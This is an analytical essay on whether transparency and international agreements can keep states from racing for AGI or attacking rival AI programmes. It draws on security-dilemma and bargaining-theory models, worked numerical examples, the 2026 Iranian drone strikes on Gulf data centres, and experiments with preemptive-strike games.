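# Whether openness and international cooperation can restrain states from aggressive responses to AI development

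## The question and the argument on each side

Governments now treat advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a matter of national security. Leaders who expect AI to make a rival far stronger may try to stop the rival's work by sabotage or force, or they may rush their own programme and neglect safety to keep up. Many people hope that openness about AI work, together with agreements between governments, will keep states from doing either. Skeptics often object that governments are run by frightened people, and that no promise can bind a state once it has become much stronger than everyone else. Both views draw on theories of war and arms races that long predate AI.

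### Powerful AI and the balance of power

Powerful AI is AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks. Most writers call it artificial general intelligence (AGI) and some call it superintelligence, with slightly different definitions. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines AGI as a system that is at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain and can pursue complex goals on its own over long periods. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of the research organisation RAND requires less breadth but adds the ability to self-improve. Enthusiasts expect explosive growth soon after such a system appears because it could improve itself.

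AI is expected to bring power because, if it can do most labour, large numbers of AI systems working together could speed up science and the economy. A state with a big enough economic and technological lead can then turn it into a military one. Theorists call the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every other state and keep that position. According to Mueller, advocates think AGI might provide military and cyber power that nobody can resist, defences good enough to stop a nuclear attack, explosive growth, and tools for manipulating an adversary's politics.

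*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, gives a hypothetical example involving submarines, which deter nuclear attack because they are hard to find. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, the field would make a century's worth of progress by 2040. The US Navy would not yet have deployed the last of its twelve planned Columbia-class submarines, and detection science would already be fifty years past the level otherwise expected at the end of that boat's life. The senior security figures whom the OpenAI team interviewed were mostly unsure what to believe. Jack Shanahan, a retired US general, described decision-makers who hear both that AI will end the human race and that it cannot add four-digit numbers.

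The political scientist James Fearon, in the same collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks the fears of domination are exaggerated. He argues that even a state with vastly better AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed one, because the defender can move its launchers, hide its submarines and deploy decoys, and the attacker cannot rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions. He may well be right, but Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI affect the risk of war more than the facts do, and he notes that AI companies have strong commercial reasons to oversell AGI.

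### What a worried state might do

An aggressive response is a hostile act against a rival's AI work, or a reckless race to avoid falling behind it. In rough order of severity, a government could choose:

1. **A crash programme.** The state pours money into its own AI and puts speed before safety. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to reach AGI first.
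2. **Covert interference.** Hackers corrupt a rival's models or software, ideally without the rival noticing.
3. **Physical sabotage and attacks on people.** Agents damage equipment or power supplies, or intimidate or kill researchers.
4. **Open strikes.** Missiles or drones hit data centres, chip factories or power stations.
5. **Wider war**, begun deliberately or reached by escalation from one of the steps above.

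Threats can accompany any of these. Under a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rivals would threaten sabotage to deter each other's bids for dominance.

Unlike the other responses, the crash programme harms nobody directly. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a state determined to arrive first also has reason to slow its competitors down, so racing can lead to the hostile acts further along the list. Secrecy matters as well as severity, because a state that expects its attack to stay hidden is hard to deter with threats of retaliation. Mueller observes, however, that attacks small enough to hide may also achieve less.

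A state worried about a rival's AI development might not respond aggressively. Mueller suggests that China's leaders could be content to let American firms develop AI first and then copy them, in which case they would want to spy on those firms rather than sabotage them. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge the probability of war over AGI to be low in absolute terms.

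A state makes a *preventive* attack because it expects its rival to be stronger later, and a *preemptive* attack because it believes the rival is about to strike. Bombing a half-built data centre to stop a future AI system would be preventive, while bombing a finished one because its AI system seemed about to disable the attacker's missiles would be preemptive. Preemptive war may be legal, but merely preventive war usually is not. Preventive war tempted governments long before AI. Bismarck called it suicide from fear of death, but he also said that no government that thought war inevitable would be foolish enough to let the enemy choose the moment.

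### The security dilemma

Both Bismarck quotations appear in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978), the essay that still frames most discussion of the subject. The security dilemma arises because many of the things a state does to be safer make others less safe, even when nobody wants a war, and no world government exists to reassure them. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbours. But Britain between the wars needed a navy to protect its shipping, and any navy able to do that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade.

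Jervis explains the problem with a story from Rousseau. Hunters will catch a stag if they all keep their posts, but if one runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. They all prefer the stag, but a hunter who doubts his companions will go for the rabbit. An AI race with this structure is a trust dilemma. Both states do best if they both hold back, but each prefers to race if it expects the other to race.

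Advocates of racing usually have a harsher game in mind, the prisoner's dilemma. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's illustration of this view, each state scores 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a state that races alone scores 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each state then does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the reward for racing alone falls from 4 to 2.5, the game becomes a trust dilemma, and a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above 80 per cent. If the loser also scores 1 instead of 0, a chance of about 67 per cent is enough. A state that can survive being exploited can wait to see what its rival does. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why Jervis thought that how much a state loses if exploited matters most in the dilemma.

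He then asked when one side's safety really does come at the other's expense, and picked out two variables. One is whether attack is easier than defence, both in what it costs to offset the other side's forces and in whether it pays to strike first. The other is whether offensive and defensive measures can be told apart. A fixed fort mostly protects, while mobile heavy artillery is most useful to someone planning to break through a fort. Together the variables give four situations:

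| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **Offence and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states arm and act like aggressors. | The dilemma remains, but states can often find policies that leave both secure. |
| **Offence and defence look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible. Preparations give warning. | Doubly stable. |

Europe before 1914 came close to the top left. Most leaders believed that attackers had the advantage, and this belief made them rush to move first, although trenches and machine guns in fact gave defenders an overwhelming advantage.

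Technology can also shift states from one cell to another. Jervis regarded missile submarines as a fortunate case because they can retaliate but are of little use for destroying each other, so one side can build more without alarming the other. He also considered a world in which submarines became easy to hunt, but thought it unlikely. Pruet and colleagues describe that world in their undersea-sensing example.

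*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a later formal model that complicates his account of the first variable. In that model, states fare best when defence has a large advantage, as he argued, but as attack gets easier their welfare falls and then rises, so they fare worst somewhere in the middle.

### A training centre as a test case

A large AI training centre, a site packed with specialised chips that developers use to build new models, is almost certainly easier to attack physically than to defend. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones directly hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, an analysis from RUSI, a British defence institute. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports outages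 in banking and payments, and notes that data centres have addresses that a drone can reach. These were commercial cloud facilities, so the strikes are evidence of how exposed such sites are, but little evidence of whether a state would bomb one to stop a rival's AI.

Destroying a building also falls far short of stopping a national programme. Mueller thinks it would take much more than a few low-casualty strikes to cripple the American AI sector, which is large and has many duplicate parts, and an open attack on it would invite retaliation from a nuclear power. Attack therefore looks easier against a single site, but perhaps not against a whole country.

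The second variable is less encouraging, because an outside observer cannot tell whether the chips are training a model to design medicines or one to break into power grids, and the same model may be able to do both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that even building AI to defend against AI-enabled threats may speed up offensive capabilities. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are nearly indistinguishable and AI is used throughout both sectors. But they think governments could make the two uses easier to tell apart, for instance by requiring military AI to run on distinct hardware.

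Guarding the site is also ambiguous. Air defences around a data centre threaten nobody's territory, but a rival that fears the work inside may see them as a way to protect that work until it is finished. Jervis gives a precedent from 1936, when the German foreign minister expected Central European countries to change their foreign policies once German forts had made it impossible for France to enter Germany. The training centre is therefore fairly close to the case Jervis calls doubly dangerous, in which attack has the advantage and defensive measures look like offensive ones, though it is uncertain how far attack has the advantage here.

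### The hopeful argument

Openness means letting others see one's AI work. That could be its science, its code, the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), its capabilities, its safety methods or its aims. Cooperation covers whatever states agree on with each other, from regular talks and warning channels to binding limits, and verification is the checking, by inspection or technical means, that a state keeps its side. The hope that these can prevent aggressive responses rests on three premises:

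- (1) Aggression springs largely from uncertainty about a rival and from misreading it.
- (2) Openness reduces both.
- (3) Agreements make mutual restraint worth keeping.

If all three are true, openness and cooperation can restrain states.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps supports the first premise. In Kreps and colleagues, she argues that the main danger is the long period before AGI arrives, when governments can only guess what their rivals have and want. She proposes a faster and more transparent race, so accepting the first premise does not commit anyone to slowing down. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, regards the speed itself as the danger.

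Jervis explains how a government can misread a rival. The government knows its own arms are defensive, assumes its rival knows this too, and concludes that a rival who objects must be planning aggression. In 1949 US Secretary of State Dean Acheson told a Senate committee that any nation which thought the new NATO treaty was directed against it should recall the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody is chasing them. He apparently did not consider that a country with no aggressive plans might still feel threatened by the treaty.

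In support of the second premise, inspection can ease states' immediate worries and give them warning of later ones, which makes it easier to cooperate in the meantime. The third premise relies on repeated cooperation. If two states split one large bargain into many small steps, neither can gain much by cheating on any single step, and both stand to lose the remaining steps if either cheats. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that racing makes sense mainly for a state that is certain its opponent will race, and that a state can influence what its opponent does.

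### The doubt

Sceptics have four premises of their own:

- (a) Some motives to attack remain even under full information.
- (b) Leaders and institutions under threat judge fearfully.
- (c) Openness can reveal exactly what frightens a rival.
- (d) The conditions for agreements that bind are often absent.

The main argument for (a) is the commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer a bargain to war, but the bargain fails because one of them will later have the power and the motive to break it. Better information about the rival's present plans does not help much with this problem. As Jervis points out about politics in general, leaders cannot bind their successors, or even their own future selves.

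One argument is that governments respond to how vulnerable they feel. Between the world wars, for example, France feared Germany far more than Britain did. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay on how rapid AI progress might lead to war, suggests that leaders may also refuse coordination they need out of national pride or fear of looking unpatriotic.

Premise (c) would apply if an inspector confirmed that a rival was a year ahead. This would remove uncertainty, but it would also confirm what the inspecting state feared. Inspection also poses a practical problem, the transparency–security trade-off, because inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also show an attacker what to target. Mueller makes a similar point about sharing technology, which may reduce a rival's suspicion while improving its ability to attack.

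For (d), sceptics can cite the dead zone, where checking would mean looking into military and commercial secrets that no government wants to show. They can also point out that treaties banning offensive weapons have historically been rare. Jervis gave two possible reasons: states do not always want to guarantee each other's security, and such weapons are hard to define.

How much follows from these four premises depends on whether one holds a strong or a weak doubt about cooperation. The strong doubt is that cooperation cannot help, and the weak doubt is that cooperation is not enough without something like deterrence, or AI systems and infrastructure sturdy enough to survive an attack. People shift between the two. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, a commentary from an Australian think tank, says "we cannot rely on trust", which sounds like the strong doubt, but then calls for restructuring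 the whole game, which might well include agreements.

The sceptical premises are qualified by "some", "can" and "often", so they support only the weak doubt. To establish the strong doubt, a sceptic would have to show that the motives that remain under full information are nearly always decisive, or that binding agreements are unattainable in every case that matters. The hopeful conclusion is only that openness and cooperation *can* restrain states, which is consistent with the weak doubt. Mueller comes close to accepting both, since he recommends talks between Washington and Beijing alongside measures that make AI facilities harder to cripple. One clear case in which an agreement restrained a frightened state would refute the strong doubt. The weak doubt is harder to refute because that would require cases in which cooperation worked without any other support.

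## Why a state might attack to stop a rival's AI

Premise (a) of the doubt, that some motives to attack remain even under full information, is less obvious than it looks. War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so whatever result they expect from fighting, some peaceful division would leave both better off. Two governments that knew everything about each other ought to be able to find that division. James Fearon set out this puzzle in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) and asked why sensible leaders sometimes fight anyway.

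One of his answers is private information. A government knows more about its own forces and resolve than its rival does, and it often has reason to mislead. It may bluff to get a better bargain, or hide a weapon that would lose its value if the rival knew about it. Both sides can then expect to gain from a war. Assurances do not correct the error, because a bluffing government would give the same ones. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that AI could make this worse. Nobody can count AI systems as they count planes or missiles, tests of what the systems can do are imprecise, and a state may enter a confrontation unaware that hackers have already compromised its systems. Openness is a natural way to prevent such wars, provided the rival can verify what it is shown.

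Fearon's other main answer is the commitment problem, which arises because no court makes states keep their promises. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traces several seemingly different kinds of war to one mechanism, a large and fast shift in power. The declining state would accept peace in return for a guaranteed share of future benefits, but both states know that its rival will later be strong enough to take that share back.

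### A worked example

Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1 today and 10 over the whole future. One of them is declining, and would win a war with probability 0.7 now but only 0.2 once its rival has powerful AI. The winner takes everything from then on, and each side loses 2 by fighting. Both governments know all these numbers.

If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 11 − 2 = 5.7. If it waits, it can get at most 1 today, which is the whole of today's stake. Later, the rival could get 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6 by fighting, so it will not settle for less than 6 of the 10, which leaves at most 4 for the declining state. Peace is therefore worth at most 5 to the declining state, less than the 5.7 it expects from fighting now, so it attacks.

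The rival gets only 0.3 × 11 − 2 = 1.3 from the war, so the two sides end up with 7 between them instead of the 11 they could have had. If the rival could commit to handing over 5 of the future 10, the declining state would get 6 from peace and the rival would keep 5, so both would be better off than in a war. But when the time came, the rival could get 6 by fighting, so it would have no reason to accept 5. Inspectors cannot solve this problem, because the declining state already understands the situation correctly.

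The numbers are arbitrary, and fairly small changes to them remove the motive to attack:

| Change to the example | Fighting now | Best possible peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 | 5 | Attack |
| War costs each side 2.5 | 5.2 | 5.5 | Peace |
| The chance of winning later falls only to 0.3 | 5.7 | 6 | Peace |
| The same fall comes in two steps: 0.45 for the first half of the future, 0.2 for the second | 5.7 | 7.5 | Peace |

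The last row shows why Powell stressed the speed of a state's decline as well as its size. After the first step, the rival could get only 0.55 × 10 − 2 = 3.5 by fighting, so the declining state can bargain for up to 6.5. A slow decline gives the two sides time to strike a series of bargains, each of which the rival has reason to keep.

### Doubt about whether the shift will come

No government today knows that a rival's AI will transform the balance of power. Let *q* be the declining state's estimate of the chance that it will. The calculation now needs an assumption about how later bargaining turns out, and a simple one is that the two sides split evenly the 4 that they save by not fighting. If the shift never comes, the declining state could still get 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5 by fighting later, so it ends up with 5 + 2 = 7. If the shift does come, it could get nothing by fighting and ends up with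 2. Adding today's 1, peace is worth

1 + 7(1 − *q*) + 2*q* = 8 − 5*q*.

This equals 5.7 when *q* is 0.46. The declining state attacks if it thinks the shift is more likely than that, and otherwise it waits. An inspection can therefore prevent a war by lowering the state's estimate from 60 per cent to 20 per cent, or cause one by raising it from 20 per cent to 60 per cent.

The threshold can be much lower when a state fears for its existence. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a starker model, in which one state gains a decisive strategic advantage and may use it to threaten the other's survival. The other state will attack before this happens if it thinks the probability of such a threat is greater than the harm from a preventive war divided by the harm from domination. If domination would be ten times as bad as war, the threshold is 10 per cent. The paper lists three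 things that America's adversaries might doubt: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would want to use it against them. A government that thought each had a 50 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, would put the chance of all three at 12.5 per cent and would attack.

But if the rival has nuclear weapons and its retaliation would be almost as bad as domination, the ratio of the two harms is close to 1. By the same formula, an attack then makes sense only for a government that is nearly certain it would otherwise be dominated. Much of the disagreement about preventive war over AI is about this ratio, and nobody has a good way to measure it.

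### When the rival can still stop

In the example, the shift in power happens without anyone choosing it, as it might from economic growth. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in *Known Unknowns* (2014), objected that most large and fast shifts come from a decision to arm, which a state can choose not to make. If the rising state has that choice and arms in plain view, the declining state attacks, and the rising state ends up with 1.3. If it does not arm, it gets 3 of the later 10. It prefers the 3, so it does not arm, and the threat of attack keeps the peace without being carried out.

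War becomes possible when the rising state can arm in secret. If the declining state doesn't notice in time, the rising state later gets 8 instead of 3. With these numbers, secret arming is worth trying if the chance of detection is below about 75 per cent. The declining state can work this out, so it may attack on suspicion alone, and it will sometimes hit a rival that was not arming. Debs and Monteiro explained the 2003 American invasion of Iraq this way. They also found that a state is more likely to attack a rival that is not arming when preventive war is more effective, because it needs less evidence before it acts.

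Openness therefore helps most while the rival can still stop. If a government can see that its rival has not begun a dangerous project, it has no reason to attack, and the rival has less reason to begin one if it expects to be seen. Once the shift is under way and nobody can or will reverse it, openness mainly confirms that it is happening, and the situation is again the one Powell describes. In Debs and Monteiro's model, peace depends on a credible threat of force as well as on visibility. The model gives some support to the case for openness, but it fits the weak doubt, that openness and agreements are not enough by themselves. The MAIM proposal relies on much the same logic.

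AI development partly resembles a decision to arm and partly resembles economic growth. A government can choose whether to fund a crash programme or permit an enormous training run, and it could in principle show others that it has refused. But much of the progress comes from companies pursuing profit, which is more like economic growth. A rival may not treat those companies as separate from the state. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers who regarded the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose program mastered the board game Go, as an extension of American state power. If Beijing thought American companies were building a weapon, a promise by Washington not to build one would not remove that worry.

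The other difficulty is speed. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI systems were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI. The rival might still be able to halt the process, but it would be strongly tempted not to, and it would have little time to prove that it had stopped.

### How likely preventive war is

The fullest attempt to apply this theory to AI is by Burdette and Demelash. Clark (2025), a founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes them at length in his newsletter *Import AI 430*. They name four variables that affect the risk of a preventive war, the first of which is the nature of the expected shift in power. The risk is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state's lead to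 last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up.

The second variable is how well an attack would work. In the worked example, victory settles the entire future, but few real attacks on an AI programme would do that. Bombing a data centre destroys chips and buildings, but the researchers, their methods and any copies of the models kept elsewhere survive, so the attack may only delay the programme. Burdette and Demelash want governments to make attacks even less effective by building dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that no small group of sites is critical.

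The third factor is how much a war would harm the attacker. The two leading AI powers are poor candidates for a preventive war because both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either one going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something ostensibly harmless.

The last variable is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, either as a war or as intolerable demands once the rival is stronger. The worked example assumes that the rival will fully exploit its advantage. Leaders who expected the rival to leave their state 5 of the future 10, out of habit, moderation or a wish to avoid trouble, would value peace at 6 and not attack. Beliefs about a rival's character can therefore matter as much as beliefs about its technology, and they are harder to check.

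Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios of how these pressures might lead to war. They conclude that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to fight to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. A plausible reason is that a state with a monopoly already knows the technology works and may expect it to make victory easier, while a state that is behind has to risk war because of a forecast, against an opponent that may soon have better weapons. Clark similarly reads the finding as a warning about leading states that believe AI is immensely powerful.

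This differs from the usual concern that a frightened laggard will attack the leader. If the leader is more likely to attack, openness about its own work will not help much. It matters more whether the laggard can show how close it is and credibly agree to stop short. But to avoid an attack, the laggard may prefer to look further behind than it is, which is again Fearon's problem of private information.

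The verdict of "unlikely" is a reasoned judgement, since no state has ever had AGI. It also depends heavily on what leaders believe. Clark points out that a government that understands how powerful AI may become could be more willing to use force over it, which is uncomfortable for people who brief governments about the technology.

### Those who expect attacks

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that some leaders facing an AI-enabled "strategic monopoly on power" may turn to preventive action. They note that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, once proposed attacking the Soviet Union before it grew too strong. Patell and Guest place them among those most worried about preventive war over AI, and Burdette and his colleagues among those least worried.

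People who want the United States to race to superintelligence usually assume that it would bring a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that, if these assumptions are true, America's rivals can draw the same conclusion and have a reason to stop the race by force. This argument works well against confident advocates of racing, but it does not show that the assumptions are true. Someone who doubts them can accept the argument and still expect no war.

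Fear of losing its nuclear deterrent could give a state a more immediate motive to attack. In Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage warns that a state may feel it has to strike first if it thinks a rival is close to neutralising its deterrent. Rendall and colleagues, despite their doubts, think governments might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. They add that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, so an AI race could help push a crisis over the island into war even if no government decided to attack an AI programme.

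Leaders may not take the threat of superintelligence seriously enough to attack over it. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they have no experience of it. That protection may not last. They also quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", although the slogan does not show a belief that AI could bring world domination.

Some analysts in Washington are already thinking about strikes. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends that Washington use a scenario exercise to work out under what circumstances and how it might act to keep China from reaching AGI. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), a machine-written entry in an AI incident monitor, says the report suggests such strikes and records wide criticism of the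 idea as reckless. Recommending an exercise to study the options is much milder than proposing strikes, but the headline alone could worry a Chinese official, who would have to guess how many people in the American government supported them.

RAND has run similar exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response from the US government, one that would have required bypassing its normal procedures. "More aggressive" need not mean an attack, and people in an exercise do not have to live with the results. Still, the pattern is what the theory predicts, since the participants who expected the largest and most lasting shift in power also felt they had the least time.

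### Whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible

The fear of an overwhelming shift assumes that AI could produce one. As quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks that in a rapid intelligence explosion, a lead of only months could separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI, and that the resulting military advantage would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that such an advantage could come partly from sensors that reveal submerged submarines and a "fog of war machine" that hides the attacker's intentions behind elaborate deceptions. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, also argues that a large AI lead could let one nuclear power disarm another without suffering devastating retaliation.

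Patell and Guest point out that for a first strike to work, the leading state would have to bring the expected harm from retaliation below the level of unacceptable disaster. A strike that destroyed 95 per cent of a rival's 400 warheads would leave 20, enough to destroy many cities. Missile defences would have to stop nearly all of those the first time anyone used them in earnest. Nobody can rehearse such a strike, as Fearon notes, and greater intelligence does not obviously make up for the missing test.

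A weaker state's nuclear weapons also limit what a stronger state can demand short of war. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani give the example of Russia. The American economy is about fifteen times as large as Russia's, and American conventional forces are far superior. Yet the United States has limited leverage on issues Russia cares enough about, because Russia can always threaten steps that raise the risk of nuclear escalation.

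Other doubts concern whether AGI would make a state more powerful. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* grants that a "wonder weapon" would change the nature of war, but argues that powerful states would still struggle to turn military capability into the political results they want. CNAS argues more broadly that a state with AGI would have to apply it to specific valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and that sometimes this might not work. Rendall and colleagues mention the view that spies could make any lead short-lived.

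They also reply to such doubts that speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas pondering how human beings could defeat them. This is a fair warning against overconfidence, but it gives no reason to expect that a disarming strike would succeed, and a government planning one would need such a reason. On present evidence, a durable, decisive advantage over a nuclear-armed state looks unlikely, though not out of the question. These arguments give little reassurance to states without nuclear weapons, which have much less protection.

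Governments may not share that assessment. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), expects China to follow American AI development closely and competently, so its beliefs about the danger will be roughly accurate. It also notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. In the worked example, that scepticism means a low *q* and therefore peace. It would be less reassuring if they changed their minds suddenly, after the evidence was overwhelming and most of the time for bargaining was gone.

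### Iran's strikes on data centres

The Iranian attacks of March 2026 seem to fit the pessimists' prediction that a state would use force against a rival's computing power. Kahn reports that drones or missiles struck all three Amazon sites, while RUSI attributes the damage in Bahrain to debris. But Iran's Fars news agency said the Bahrain site was deliberately targeted "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Another Iranian agency, Tasnim, listed the offices and infrastructure of Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and other American technology companies as legitimate targets.

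Iran's stated reason for the strikes was that it suspected the data centres were already providing military support. According to Kahn, the US military runs some of its work on Amazon's cloud, including Anthropic's AI model Claude, which it uses for some intelligence functions. No independent source has established whether the strikes affected this work. RUSI's analysts think it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether these particular buildings handled military work. They suggest that Iran also wanted to hurt the Gulf states and American companies, and to disrupt daily life.

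None of those aims makes the strikes a preventive attack on AI development. A preventive attacker expects to be weaker later, so it starts a fight it could have avoided. Iran was already at war with the United States and Israel, so it did not have to weigh the losses from starting a war against the danger of waiting. In the terms of the worked example, it was already taking the loss of 2. The buildings were also in countries that were not about to overtake Iran with a new AI system.

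Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, argues that Iran wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf's planned AI projects, including a five-gigawatt campus in the United Arab Emirates. If he is right, the strikes were aimed partly at future capacity, which brings the case closer to prevention. Even then, the target was the Gulf's economic future and its reputation for safety, and Iran used an existing war to attack them.

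Soliman says the attempt failed. Gulf governments said they would press on, and the investment company Brookfield confirmed that a $20 billion data-centre partnership in Qatar would go ahead. He also reports that, up to 6 May, 253 of the 5,208 drones Iran launched got through, or about one in twenty, as did 150 of its 2,201 ballistic missiles. That was enough to damage individual sites, but it fits Mueller's view that a few strikes would not cripple a large AI sector.

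## Fear in governments and what it does to decisions

The declining state in the worked example attacked after comparing 5.7 with 5, as a calm government would, and not out of fear in the ordinary sense. Premise (b) of the doubt adds that leaders and institutions under threat judge fearfully. They may expect attacks that nobody is planning, or strike when they would do better to wait, and then showing them the facts might not stop them.

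### Three meanings of "fear"

A government may be called frightened because it has judged the danger from a rival to be high. The word may also mean that its leaders feel fear, which affects their patience and attention, or that its institutions plan for the worst out of habit, which they can do even if nobody who works there is frightened.

In 1981 the KGB began an operation known as RYAN to look for signs that NATO was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. It told officers abroad to watch for things such as lights burning late in government buildings. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that because Moscow had asked for alarming signs, his colleagues reported ones they did not believe in. Their reports then gave Moscow more to worry about.

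Better information can correct a government's mistaken estimate of a threat, but it will only confirm an accurate one. It is less reliable at calming fear, since a frightened leader may distrust good news. Reassurance about a rival's intentions probably has the least effect on military planners. They often leave intentions out by habit, because a government can change its intentions in a day but needs years to build an arsenal. Planners might respond to proof that the rival lacks some capability, or to new orders about what to look for.

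### The preemptive strike game

Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, devised a game to test whether people will attack someone merely because that person could attack them. Two strangers sit at separate computers with 1,500 yen each, and for 60 seconds either of them may press a button. If neither does, both keep their money. Whoever presses first pays 100 yen, and the other player loses 1,000 yen and can't retaliate.

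Nearly half the players attacked, even though nobody could make money by attacking a partner who was not going to attack. In a one-sided version where only one player had a button, just 1 of 26 participants pressed it. That version removed the risk of being attacked first, but a spiteful player could still do the other person just as much harm, so spite explains very little of the result.

The game is a trust dilemma in which the better choice depends on *p*, the chance that the other player presses. A player who waits can expect 1,500 − 1,000*p*. A player who presses gets 1,400 if the other waits and, assuming each is equally likely to be first, an average of 950 if both press, for an expected 1,400 − 450*p*. Pressing is better once *p* is above about 18 per cent. Almost everyone would have been content with peace, but nearly half the players pressed, so attacking was the better bet and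 the players' fear was accurate because so many others shared it.

Other researchers have varied the stakes. Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016), in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, used smaller sums, and Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi (2017), in *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression*, reduced the damage an attack could do. Nir Halevy of Stanford ran a version in dollars, which Chipman (2017) describes in *The Value of Hope*. The same calculation gives a break-even point for each:

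| Version | Both wait | Attacker | Victim | Attacking pays if *p* is above | Share who attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013, original | 1,500 yen | 1,400 | 500 | 18% | nearly half |
| 2016, one against one | 500 yen | 400 | 100 | 40% | about 40% |
| 2017, less damage | 1,000 yen | 900 | 500 | 33% | 19% |
| 2017, in dollars | $3 | $2.50 | $0.50 | 33% | 50% |

The players were evidently not making this calculation. Those in the 2016 version attacked almost as often as those in the original, although they needed to be far more pessimistic to justify attacking. Waiting was clearly the better choice only in the version with less damage, where 19 per cent of 176 students attacked. These were separate experiments with different people, so the comparison is weak evidence about causes, but the low figure fits Jervis's view that the dilemma depends most on how much one loses if exploited.

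The game leaves out the hope of gain, which is often a stronger motive. In *A Study of the Triggers of Conflict and Emotional Reactions* (Caldara, McBride and colleagues, 2017), participants could pay $1 to destroy up to $10 of a stranger's earnings. When only one person could do this, 7 per cent did. When both could, 18 per cent did, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. When the attacker could keep the money, 72 per cent attacked. Burdette and Demelash judge that a state is more likely to fight for its own AI monopoly than against a rival's, and these results make that look more plausible.

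### Whether the attackers felt afraid

These results are limited evidence about fear as an emotion. Using a questionnaire, Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi found that in the version with less damage, players who attacked said they had worried more beforehand that their partner would press first, scoring 5.47 on a seven-point scale against 3.72 for the rest. But worrying that someone will attack is close to expecting it. The students also filled in the questionnaire after the game, so those who had attacked may have reported more worry to justify what they did.

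Halevy tried to change how people felt before they played a game in which they could attack. Players whom he had made fearful attacked 49 per cent of the time, about the same as the 50 per cent in a control group, while hopeful players attacked only 31 per cent of the time. Halevy points out that people can feel hope and fear together, and that a partner can raise someone's hopes without first removing the threat. If the same were true of governments, negotiators might reduce the risk of attack by offering some prospect of improvement, which they can often do long before anyone can offer safety.

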